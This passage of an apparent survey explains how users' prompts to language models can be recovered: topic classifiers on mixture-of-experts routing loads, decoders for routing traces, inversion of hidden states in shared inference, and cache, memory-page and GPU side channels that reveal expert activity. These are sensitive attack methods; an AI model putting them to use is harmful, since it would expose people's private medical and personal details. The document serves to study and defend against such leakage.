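The method works as long as prompts on one topic repeatedly produce similar loads and prompts on another topic produce different ones. The attacker didn't have to find out what expert 1 does. It might process medical terms, long nouns or a mixture that no one could describe. Renumbering the four experts and rearranging the entries in all three rows to match would leave both distances the same.

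Prompt length also affects the distances in this example. A 20-token prompt with the same proportions would have loads of 8, 6, 4 and 2. Its squared distance to the cardiology average would be 30, almost as large as the 32 between the two topics' averages. Dividing each load by the prompt's total gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for both unknown prompts, which removes the effect of length.

Like other closed-world classifiers, this one would label a cake recipe as cardiology or contract law. It also gives every expert the same weight, although experts 2 and 3 have the same average load for both topics and so don't help distinguish the topics. A trained classifier can learn which experts are informative. Avinash used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each category and converts the sums into probabilities. Ding and colleagues used a small three-layer neural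 network, which can also learn combinations, such as two experts that are informative only when both are heavily loaded.

### How many experts respond differently to different topics

Before they trained any classifier, Ding and colleagues checked whether the loads in DeepSeek-V2 Lite differ between topics at all. They used synthetic prompts about illnesses, with 100 prompts per illness, and compared two illnesses at a time with a t-test. For each expert, this test divides the difference between the two average loads by the uncertainty of that difference:

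$$t = \frac{\bar{L}_A - \bar{L}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

$\bar{L}_A$ is the expert's average load for illness A, $s_A$ is the standard deviation of that load and $n_A$ is the number of prompts. If an expert receives an average of 12 tokens from prompts about one illness and 10 from prompts about another, with a standard deviation of 3 for both and 100 prompts each, $t$ is about 4.7. Ding and colleagues counted a difference as significant if $t$ exceeded 4.5 in either direction. If the prompts are independent, chance alone exceeds that threshold less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

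Between the common cold and hemophilia, 353 of the 1,664 experts (21 percent) differed significantly. Between liver cancer and colon cancer, 85 (5 percent) did. Ding and colleagues conclude that more experts differ when the topics are further apart in meaning. That is plausible, but they tested only two pairs, and the names of the two cancers share a word, so the smaller difference could reflect similar wording rather than similar topics.

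They also compared individual tokens of the answer, using 100 sets of selected experts for each token. The word "I" and a semicolon differed significantly at 333 experts, and the digits 1 and 2 differed at 87. These numbers are close to those for the two pairs of illnesses, so changing a single token can affect about as many experts as changing the topic. Even an expert that differs significantly between two topics may be a weak guide to the topic of a single prompt. In the example with averages of 12 and 10, the loads would overlap heavily, and a guess based on that expert alone would be right only about 63 percent of the time. A classifier becomes accurate by combining information from many such experts.

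### Identifying one of 116 illnesses

For the full attack, Ding and colleagues built a synthetic dataset from openly available health records. Each prompt mentioned a patient's age, gender, blood type and illness. Some prompts inserted these details into fixed templates, such as a request for advice about a patient of a certain age with a certain diagnosis. Others were free-text descriptions written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Short prompts had about 50 tokens and long ones about 150. The researchers trained the classifier on 8,000 records and tested it on 2,000 others. There were 116 possible illnesses, so random guessing would be right 0.86 percent of the time.

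| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE | TinyMixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, short | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, long | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |
| Template, short | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Template, long | 97.9% | 96.0% | 53.8% |

The near-perfect results are for templates, which always contain the name of the illness and keep most of the surrounding words the same. Those words contribute similar loads each time, so the classifier mainly has to recognize which name was inserted. The results show a realistic danger for a medical service that sends standardized forms to a language model. They are weaker evidence about patients who describe a problem in their own words, and accuracy was already a little lower on a template that the classifier hadn't seen in training.

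The free-text results are more relevant to ordinary chats, and for the two larger models they are still 65 to 110 times better than guessing. But one language model wrote all these prompts. It may have described each illness in much the same way, with the same symptoms in the same order, whereas real patients would vary more. The test also had no prompts about other illnesses or non-health topics.

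Ding and colleagues say that shorter prompts leak more because the private details make up a larger share of the text. Many of their results fit this explanation. On DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, accuracy for blood type in free text fell from 45.7 percent for short prompts to 26.6 percent for long ones, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. But accuracy for illness in free text rose with prompt length for both larger models, and for Qwen1.5-MoE it rose by 20 percentage points. This is possibly because a longer description of an illness mentions more symptoms and treatments, which give further clues, while a blood type appears only once and additional text dilutes it. If so, the classifier had learned something about the topic as well as the illness's name. Removing the names from the prompts would test this, but the researchers didn't try it.

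TinyMixtral leaked much less, though the 9.5 percent accuracy is still 11 times the rate for guessing. Each layer selects two of only four experts, which allows 6 possible sets per token, compared with about 75 million in DeepSeek-V2 Lite. Its whole vector has 48 numbers. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to TinyMixtral's few, unspecialized experts. The number of experts is probably important, but TinyMixtral also has less than a twentieth of the parameters and was trained without an objective to balance load across experts, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

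The same method works to some extent on images. Ding and colleagues gave photographs of celebrities to DeepSeek-VL2, a model that accepts both text and images, always with the same written instruction. Classifiers used the expert loads to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about each face, with an average accuracy of 85 percent. That average may overstate the attack's success. Baldness and hats were among the attributes with the highest accuracy, but both are probably rare in the photographs, so a classifier could score well on them by always answering "no". A harder test was to identify the person among 300 candidates. The first guess was right 25 percent of the time, compared with 0.33 percent for random guessing.

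### Distinguishing kinds of task

Avinash asked the broader question of whether routing signatures reveal what kind of task a prompt sets. The experiment used OLMoE, an open model that selects 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. The model has 16 layers, so each signature had 1,024 numbers. The 80 prompts were divided equally among programming, mathematics, stories and factual questions.

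Avinash compared signatures using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signatures have the same proportions and 0 when they share no active experts. In the worked example, the unknown prompt has a similarity of 0.97 to the cardiology average and 0.59 to the contract-law average. In OLMoE, similarity averaged 0.84 between prompts in the same category and 0.62 between prompts in different categories.

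Even random routing makes prompts look fairly similar, so we need a baseline to interpret these numbers. If a router spread tokens evenly regardless of content, every signature would be close to uniform. Avinash simulated this and found that the resulting similarity was lower than that measured for real prompts of the same kind and higher than that for prompts of different kinds, so load balancing can't explain the pattern.

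Logistic regression correctly identified the category of 74 out of 80 prompts, or 92.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Avinash divided the prompts into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. With so few prompts, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 85 and 97 percent. The categories were least distinct in the early layers and most distinct around layer 13.

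The four categories also differ in obvious ways, since a request for a program and a request for a story share little vocabulary. Factual questions about cardiology and contract law could be harder to tell apart. Avinash didn't compare the result with a classifier that only counts words, so it isn't clear how difficult the task was. The recordings also included 32 tokens that the model generated in reply to each prompt, and the signatures may partly reflect those.

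Avinash explicitly avoids claiming that any expert corresponds to a skill a person could name. Avinash also argues on theoretical grounds that if the hidden states of two tasks have different distributions, their routing must differ. This is too strong, because a router can map different hidden states to the same experts, but the classification result doesn't depend on it.

### Reading the subject from neurons and hidden states

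Dense models have no experts, but their hidden states and neuron activations also vary with the subject. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025), researchers gave samples from 12 datasets to two dense models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the hidden states, which measures how widely the values are spread. Plotted across layers, the results formed a curve with a characteristic shape for each domain, and different instructions for the same domain barely changed that shape. In Mistral-7B, the differences between domains persisted throughout the second half of the layers. Medical and mathematical texts overlapped in both models, especially in Gemma-2B. Some overlap is unsurprising because the standard deviation reduces a long list of values to a single number.

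A more detailed record allows finer distinctions. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) examined which neurons tend to be active together in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small dense model, and used these patterns to predict the subject of exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro. A linear classifier, which relies on a weighted sum like logistic regression, could separate the patterns for different subjects. The study also fixed the activation of individual neurons at different values and measured how the model's output changed. One neuron in the 12th layer had an unusually large effect on questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the neuron helps process those subjects, although an attacker wouldn't need to know that.

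The choice of layer matters here too. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subjects. In layer 5, nearly every pair of subjects shared many of them. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still shared many but dissimilar ones shared far fewer, with the clearest separation in layer 25. By layer 35, the overlap had increased again. Someone who could record only one layer would learn most about the subject from a middle layer.

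Such records are harder for an outsider to obtain than expert loads, because there are no busy and idle experts to detect through the hardware. These experiments mainly concern people who already have access to the model's internal values.

### Do experts specialize by topic or by token?

Researchers disagree about how far experts, which are subnetworks of a model, specialize by topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one camp that thinks experts specialize in broad fields such as biology or programming, and another that thinks they mostly respond to surface features such as grammar. The paper argues for a third position, that experts perform narrow operations which often occur only in one field. For instance, one expert in OLMoE handles citations in patents and legal texts. Experts in early layers tend to handle parts of words, those in the middle handle grammar, and deeper ones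 retrieve knowledge about a field.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain specialization in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* by the router's dependence on the hidden state. The router must give similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states, and context affects the hidden state more in deeper layers. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in the first layer in an everyday text and a programming text, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. On this account, an expert has no subject area of its own, and topics produce different routing because they produce different hidden states.

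In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) provide the clearest evidence that experts don't each have a single topic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into many narrow features, such as a particular subject or grammatical construction. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its features would all fall into one group. They fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for features chosen at random. An expert's features are slightly more closely related than a random selection, but most are about unrelated things.

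Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also typically rewards the router for using all the experts. If a small batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router can do this only by spreading each topic over many experts.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, try to reconcile the two camps by looking at the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they picked out the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most to processing a given kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two separate samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. Neurons important for only one kind were spread over many experts, but 13 to 23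 percent of the experts, depending on the model, held 66 to 83 percent of them. The router also sent these experts more tokens when the text was of the matching kind. An expert can thus serve several topics and still receive more tokens from some than from others.

In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that words common to all kinds of text account for part of the overlap in activated experts between topics. But the difference between topics largely remained when they looked only at those words, so the context also affects which experts a word activates.

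This debate may matter little to an attacker, because a classifier can use routing patterns that don't depend on meaning. An expert that responds only to the ending "-itis", for example, will still receive more tokens from prompts about arthritis and bronchitis than from prompts about contracts. Strong specialization by field doesn't seem to be necessary either. Of the six models that Zhou and colleagues studied, a version of Qwen1.5-MoE had the weakest link between topic and routing, and the share of tokens sent to the matching experts differed by less than 4 percentage points. Yet Ding and colleagues identified illnesses from free text more accurately on Qwen1.5-MoE than on any other model they tested.

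It is harder to tell whether a classifier has learned the topic or something that accompanies it. Zhou and colleagues also compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended tasks on the same subject. The two formats shared only 35 percent of their most important neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67 percent for samples in the same format. The author's style also affects which experts activate. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one author. A classifier trained on prompts from a single source may therefore have learned that source's format or style rather than its topics.

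Some layers reveal very little about a prompt during prefill. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon, and the two texts activated almost identical experts in the deeper layers. The researchers then used a single unrelated paragraph to choose 20 of the 32 experts to remove from each of the last two layers. The model still predicted prompts on four different topics almost as well. They suspect that the final layers are already preparing the start of the answer, which is always similar for this model. ERNIE-4.5, which lacks structured reasoning, showed no comparable effect.

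This seems to conflict with Avinash's finding that the deeper layers of OLMoE separate tasks best, but the models differ, and Avinash's recordings included generated tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, the activated experts also began to diverge between topics once the model was answering the exam question. An attacker who saw only the last layers of that model during prefill could learn almost nothing about the topic, but could learn more by recording while the model answered.

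## Can the words themselves be recovered from activations?

Expert loads are often enough to identify a prompt's topic, but recovering its words generally takes a more detailed record. Researchers have recovered most of the words in short texts from routing traces and nearly all of some long prompts from hidden states. In these experiments, the attacker already had an accurate record of the model's activity and usually knew a lot about the model.

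### How much information a routing trace can hold

It takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information to distinguish $N$ equally likely possibilities, so one bit distinguishes two and two bits distinguish four. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits. The average is lower in ordinary text because some tokens are much more common than others.

The 35,960 possible sets of experts at each layer allow at most 15.1 bits. A single layer therefore can't assign a different set to every token in the vocabulary. Over all 24 layers, the maximum is

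$$24 \times \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits per token},$$

about 20 times as much as it takes to name the token.

The real amount is smaller because the router uses some sets much more often than others. To account for this, Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of each layer's selections:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{S} p_\ell(S)\,\log_2 p_\ell(S).$$

Here $p_\ell(S)$ is the share of tokens for which layer $\ell$ selects the set $S$. The estimates for the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer. A router choosing among about 380 equally common sets would give the same average.

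Even 206 bits is an upper limit, because the information from different layers partly overlaps. If two layers always made matching choices, the second would add no information, but the sum would still include it. Nuriyev and Kulp found a lot of overlap among the first seven layers. Layers around the 11th had less in common with either the early or the late ones.

A capacity of 206 bits is enough to encode a token's identity, but it doesn't prove that anyone can recover it. If the router picked experts at random, the trace would reach the maximum of 363 bits and reveal nothing about the text. Real routers make the same selections whenever they process the same text, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. However, some of the variation reflects the words before a token instead of the token itself, and the router may pick the same experts for two similar tokens. An attacker also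 needs a practical way to translate selections back into words, so researchers have to build and test a decoder to find out how much text a trace reveals.

### Decoding routing traces

Ding and colleagues used the simplest decoder, logistic regression, to reconstruct the answers of DeepSeek-V2 Lite. For each token of an answer, the decoder takes the active experts as input and selects a token from its entire vocabulary.

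The researchers trained the decoder on 90 percent of the records from a dataset and tested it on the rest. It identified 93.6 percent of tokens in answers to a varied set of synthetic prompts, 91.5 percent in answers to medical questions and 91.9 percent in answers to financial ones. The model's own software made these records, so they contained no errors from hardware measurements.

Many of the mistakes barely changed the meaning, such as "home" for "house" or "development" for "advancement". Others changed important details. In an answer about Nvidia's history, 1999 became 1989, and in a text about a speech in Sydney, the Four Seasons Hotel became the "Sixhour Hotel". These examples show that an attacker could recover more than 90 percent of an answer and still get a name or date wrong.

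Accuracy also depended on the training data. When Ding and colleagues trained the decoder on one dataset and tested it on another, it identified 67.8 to 86.3 percent of tokens. They attribute the drop to specialized words missing from the training data. Training on all three datasets brought accuracy back above 91 percent on each.

Nuriyev and Kulp attempted a harder task. They used ordinary web text and the full vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, and decoded the model's input rather than its output. Their first decoder is a small neural network that uses the expert selections for one token at a time. The second is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It takes the selections for a whole passage and predicts all the tokens together. It uses attention in both directions, so the experts selected for later tokens can help it identify earlier ones.

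| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in top five | Correct token in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Whole passage | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

When the first decoder was wrong, the correct token was among its next nine guesses more than half the time. A token's selections often narrow the choice to a few candidates, and the surrounding text can then show which is correct. For example, if a set of selections fits both "bank" and "tank", and the neighboring tokens are probably "central" and "rates", the word is almost certainly "bank".

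Nuriyev and Kulp present their results as an improvement on logistic regression, but Ding and colleagues report higher percentages than the single-token network achieved. The two experiments aren't directly comparable. A trace from DeepSeek-V2 Lite can hold up to 680 bits per token, because there are about 75 million possible sets of experts at each of 26 layers. The datasets were also narrower, with between 17,832 and 39,867 different tokens in the answers, and a single model wrote all the answers.

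### The conditions behind the 91 percent figure

Nuriyev and Kulp trained the second decoder on 100 million tokens and tested it on another 10 million. Accuracy declined gradually when they used less training data. They divided the text into passages of 32 tokens, and the decoder correctly identified about 29 tokens per passage on average. If errors were independent, about 5 percent of passages would be completely correct. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult passages.

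The attacker in the main test also had several advantages:

- **Complete traces:** The decoder received the selections from all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure accuracy with fewer layers, since this would have required training new decoders.
- **Clean traces:** Every recorded selection was correct. In a separate test with randomly altered selections, accuracy fell but the attack still recovered some text.
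- **The same model:** The training and test traces both came from gpt-oss-20b. A decoder for one model may not work on another, or even on a copy with its experts in a different order.
- **Short passages:** The decoder recovered some information from longer passages, but Nuriyev and Kulp didn't systematically test how accuracy changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The model processed each 32-token passage on its own. Context affects routing, so the same passage could produce a different trace if it followed other text in a long prompt.

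Some of the accuracy probably comes from the decoder's knowledge of English. Weiss and colleagues relied on similar knowledge to reconstruct answers from token lengths. Knowing English helps with predictable phrases but not with a password or an account number. Nuriyev and Kulp chose their web text partly because it contains passwords and keys for online services. But the 91.2 percent is an average over all tokens, most of them ordinary words, so it doesn't measure how often the decoder would recover such a secret. Testing the decoder on random strings of tokens would show how much it can recover from the trace without guessing from context.

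### Do different prompts always produce different hidden states?

In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each token's hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 65,536 bits, compared with at most 363 bits for a token's routing trace in gpt-oss-20b.

Activations may not be enough to identify the prompt, because many of a model's operations discard information. ReLU, for example, outputs zero for every negative input. Two different prompts might therefore produce exactly the same hidden state.

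In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions and with probability 1, different prompts always produce different hidden states at their last token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

Suppose a toy model with a single parameter $\theta$ turns prompt A into the number $\theta$ and prompt B into $\theta^2$. The two results are equal only if $\theta$ is 0 or 1. If someone picks $\theta$ at random from a continuous range, the probability of picking either value is zero.

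The proof extends this to a real model in three steps. First, take two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and consider the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

If the model's components are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness, then $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

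Second, Nikolaou and colleagues show that $h$ is not zero everywhere by finding one set of parameters that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for instance, they set the attention mechanism so that the last position copies information from that token. Since developers start training from random parameters, the probability of starting with a collision (two prompts with the same state) is zero. This holds for all pairs at once because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite.

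Third, training has to preserve this property. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Nikolaou and colleagues show that such a step can't reduce a region of parameter space that has volume to one with zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

The proof covers gradient descent, including the common version that uses a small batch of examples at each step. Developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods such as Adam, so tests on trained models also matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per layer, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states in each of two models, added every possible next token to each prompt, and again found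 no collisions.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Injectivity means that a hidden state belongs to only one prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues developed a procedure, SIPIT, to find it. The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer.

A token's hidden state, like its vectors in a KV cache, doesn't depend on later tokens, so the attacker can find the first token by running candidates through the model until one produces the recorded state. They keep that token and repeat the search for each later position. The search resembles the attacks on prefix caches, except that the attacker can run it on their own computer without measuring response times.

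For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes at most 320,000 trials, whereas there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts. SIPIT reduces the work further by trying the most promising candidates first. It chooses them using gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the hidden state.

In a test with GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, SIPIT recovered all of 100 20-token prompts exactly. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings, so the method doesn't depend on predictable text, though the routing decoder may. SIPIT also recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with heavily rounded weights. It took about two minutes per prompt for Mistral-7B and nine for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary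 four times as large.

### Attacks on models shared between computers

When a large model needs more memory than any one of their computers has, strangers can run it together by dividing its layers among their machines. This is called collaborative inference, and PETALS is one system that works this way. The user's computer processes the first layers and sends the resulting hidden states to the next participant, who processes more layers and passes the results on. The prompt never leaves the user's computer as text, but every later participant receives a hidden state for each token in the prompt.

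Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, assume that one participant does their share of the work correctly but secretly keeps the hidden states. Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would take too long with a model of 65 billion parameters, so they begin with an approximate answer. The attacker starts from arbitrary vectors in place of the prompt's tokens and adjusts them until they produce nearly the recorded states:

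$$\min_{v}\ \lVert F(v) - A \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \min_{t} \lVert v_i - E(t) \rVert^2.$$

$A$ is the recorded set of hidden states, $F$ represents the layers before the attacker's, $v_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and $E(t)$ is the vector the model uses for token $t$. The first term measures how well the output of $F$ matches $A$. The second keeps each $v_i$ close to the vector of a real token, because many other vectors would match almost as well without corresponding to any text. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

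The attacker then chooses actual tokens from left to right. At each position, the shortlist contains the ten tokens closest to the adjusted vector and ten likely next tokens predicted by a smaller language model. The attacker runs each candidate through the layers and keeps the one that best matches the recorded state.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers the same situation and one in which a safety auditor receives hidden states to check for false statements or attempts to misuse the model. When the attacker has the weights, the paper's method for deep layers also adjusts vectors to match the record. It builds each vector from about 4,000 basic components instead of choosing directly among 128,000 tokens, which makes the search more stable.

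They also tested attackers without the weights. One trains a related public model to imitate the target and then inverts the copy. Another submits known texts, observes the resulting hidden states, and trains a separate model to translate those states back into text.

The table compares results from these studies. Qu and colleagues measure the share of tokens recovered in the right position. Dong and colleagues use an F1 score, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

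| Study | What the attacker knows | Model and prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | All the weights | GPT-2 Small, 20 tokens | 100% of tokens |
| Qu and colleagues | All the weights | Llama-65B, airline reviews | 88.4% of tokens |
| Qu and colleagues | The original weights but not others' later changes | Guanaco-65B, airline reviews | 85.4% of tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | All the weights | Llama-3-8B, one medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | F1 of 86.9 |
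| Dong and colleagues | A related public model | Medical version of Llama-3-8B, mental health prompts | F1 of 43.4 at best |
| Dong and colleagues | Only known texts and their hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B, mental health prompts | F1 of 90.8 at best |

In both tests by Qu and colleagues, the attacker was the last of four participants and had to work back through 60 layers. Under the same conditions, the best earlier method recovered only 22.8 percent of tokens from Llama-65B. However, the new attack fully recovered only 66 percent of names and other key terms, which often consist of several tokens. If each token has an 88.4 percent chance of being correct, a three-token name will be completely correct about 69 percent of the time. In one airline review, the attack reproduced most of the text word for word but turned flight JP650 into "pp250" and lost part of the date.

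Qu and colleagues also prove that trying every token at each position would, in principle, recover the prompt perfectly. Their attack chooses from a shortlist of about 20 candidates, so many of its errors occur because the correct token isn't on the list. SIPIT instead continues through the vocabulary until it finds a match, but its largest recovery test used a model of 8 billion parameters.

This also helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about depth. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the hidden states of different prompts usually move further apart in deeper layers, which should make them easier to distinguish. Dong and colleagues generally found it harder to recover prompts from deep layers. On prompts of up to 63 tokens given to Llama-2-7B, exact recovery fell from 53 percent at the second layer to 32 percent at the 16th and 4 percent at the last. The deeper states may contain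 just as much information about the prompt, but methods that adjust vectors step by step have more trouble recovering it.

### What happens without the exact weights

The two studies differ more on models whose weights the attacker only partly knows. Qu and colleagues tested models that others had adapted with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Their attack alternates between estimating the prompt and estimating the missing weights, and it lost only a few percentage points. Dong and colleagues' imitation attack did much worse. Its best average F1 was 43.4 for the medical model and about 31 for Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had developed further from Llama-3. One likely reason is that its target models had changed more, but the studies also used different methods and measures.

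Training a model to translate hidden states can be done without the weights but requires suitable examples. Dong and colleagues trained theirs on general instructions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the translation model did well on mental health prompts, but its best average F1 on programming prompts was only 60.4. It wrote fluently but sometimes left out whole sentences, whereas adjusting vectors tends to leave strange words and symbols in the text.

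### Rounding and incomplete records

The injectivity theorem assumes that a model computes with unlimited precision. In the toy model with $\theta = 1.001$, prompts A and B produce 1.001 and 1.002001. These numbers differ, as the theorem requires, but both round to 1.00 at two decimal places.

Real models round too, which makes collisions unavoidable when prompts are long enough. If each number has 16 bits, the final hidden state in Llama-3-8B can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Identifying one of the model's 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible final states, and some of those prompts must share a state. Nearly all of them would be meaningless strings, and two real messages may never collide, but the theorem can't guarantee that they won't on an actual computer. SIPIT avoids the problem because it uses a hidden state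 for every token, so the record grows with the prompt.

SIPIT can also tolerate some error in the record. It still finds the right token if the error is less than half the distance between the closest two candidates:

$$\text{error} < \frac{1}{2}\min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h(\pi, v) - h(\pi, v') \rVert.$$

Here $\pi$ is the text recovered so far and $h(\pi, v)$ is the hidden state that token $v$ would produce after $\pi$. The margin may be much smaller in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest of the 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

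Operators often use much coarser rounding, called quantization, to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights, and Dong and colleagues found that quantizing the weights barely affected their translation attack. But these tests provide little evidence about errors in the record itself, because an attacker who runs the same quantized model gets the same rounding, and one who trains on its hidden states can learn to allow for it.

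Rounding the hidden states before sending them is a more direct test. Qu and colleagues found that prompts could still be recovered with high accuracy at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, recovery accuracy fell considerably, but so did the quality of the model's answers.

Missing records can be a bigger obstacle. Under the theorem, the last token's hidden state in principle identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT needs the hidden states of all the tokens. An attacker with only the last one could not confirm the first token before guessing the second, and might have to search through complete prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

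The theorem doesn't extend to routing traces either. Different hidden states can lead to the same selection of experts. The selection also changes abruptly when two experts swap places in the ranking, so it lacks the smoothness the proof requires. The collision tests used only dense models, which have no routing. The evidence that routing traces reveal words therefore comes entirely from decoders that researchers have trained and tested.

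## How could an outsider learn which experts were activated?

An operator can easily record which experts a prompt activates. An outsider might learn this by reading the operator's logs, running part of the model themselves, taking measurements on hardware they share with the model, or sending requests that the server processes together with the victim's.

### Logs and dishonest hosts

A log is the most accurate source because it contains the router's actual selections. An employee, a monitoring company that receives the log, or a hacker could read it. They could identify a prompt's topic from the totals for a whole request, or recover most of its words from a full routing trace.

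A company or volunteer that runs some of the model's layers for others also sees the routing in those layers, but it usually has more informative data. It receives hidden states, from which Qu and colleagues recovered most of a prompt's tokens, and it may store part of the KV cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a provider can recover a prompt from the KV cache of a single layer. A host that runs only a few experts has less data, because it receives hidden states only for the tokens routed to those experts.

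### Measuring activity from the same machine

A malicious program or a co-tenant has no such data and must rely on the model's effects on shared hardware. Ding and colleagues developed MoEcho, a set of four methods for measuring these effects, two for models running on an ordinary processor (CPU) and two for models running on GPUs. On each kind of chip, one method estimates expert loads during prefill and the other identifies the active experts for each token during decode. The methods for estimating loads rely on the software running a layer's experts one after another.

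The first method uses the processor's caches, small and fast memories that hold recently used data and instructions. The attacker's program runs on the same core (one of the processor's computing units) as the model and constantly loads dummy data. When the model uses a cache, it displaces some of the attacker's data, and the attacker's next load takes longer. Each expert performs three matrix multiplications, and each begins with a short burst of activity in the instruction cache. The attacker can use these bursts to estimate when an expert starts and finishes, and then calculate how many tokens it processed, because its running time is proportional to that number. About 2 percent of the bursts go undetected because other programs interrupt the attacker's program. To compensate, the attacker also monitors a second cache, which the third multiplication uses less heavily than the first two.

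The second method uses memory pages, the blocks in which an operating system manages memory. The system can move a page out of memory and load it again when a program needs it. The attacker gets the system to move one page of each expert out of memory, waits for the model to generate a token, and then measures how long each page takes to load. If the model has used an expert, that expert's page is already back in memory and loads quickly. In an example from DeepSeek-V2 Lite, six of the 64 pages at one layer loaded quickly, which matches the six experts the router selects.

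On GPUs, an attacker can infer expert loads from performance counters, which record hardware activity to help developers speed up their programs. A GPU processes an expert's tokens in parallel, using more threads (parallel streams of work) when there are more tokens. The attacker reads how many threads the GPU used for an operation that each expert performs exactly once.

The last method uses address translation. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware converts into physical ones, and a GPU keeps recent conversions in a cache. The attacker fills this cache with conversions for their own data, lets the model generate a token, and times an access to each expert's part of memory. A fast access suggests the model has just used that part. However, each cache entry covers a region of memory that neighboring experts share, so an idle expert between two active ones can appear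 active. In one case, the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, and the attack wrongly added 61.

| Method | What it estimates | Agreement with the true record | Delay added to the model's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor caches | Expert loads | Correlation of 0.901 | 1.2% |
| Memory pages | Active experts for each token | 99.2% identified | 4.4% |
| GPU performance counters | Expert loads | Correlation of 0.993 | 7.9% |
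| GPU address translation | Active experts for each token | 94.3% identified | 5.0% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true loads. The paper isn't fully consistent about the two GPU methods. Elsewhere it calls the correlation for performance counters perfect and gives an error rate of 3.4 percent for address translation, which doesn't match the 94.3 percent in its overall evaluation.

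### How much text the measurements reveal

Ding and colleagues then gave these estimates to the classifiers they had trained on direct records. With loads estimated from either the processor caches or the GPU counters, MoEcho recovered private details from 99.8 percent of short health prompts that followed a known template and were sent to DeepSeek-V2 Lite, compared with 99.9 percent using direct records. It recovered 92.8 percent of the tokens in the model's answers using memory pages and 82.5 percent using address translation, compared with 93.6 percent using direct records.

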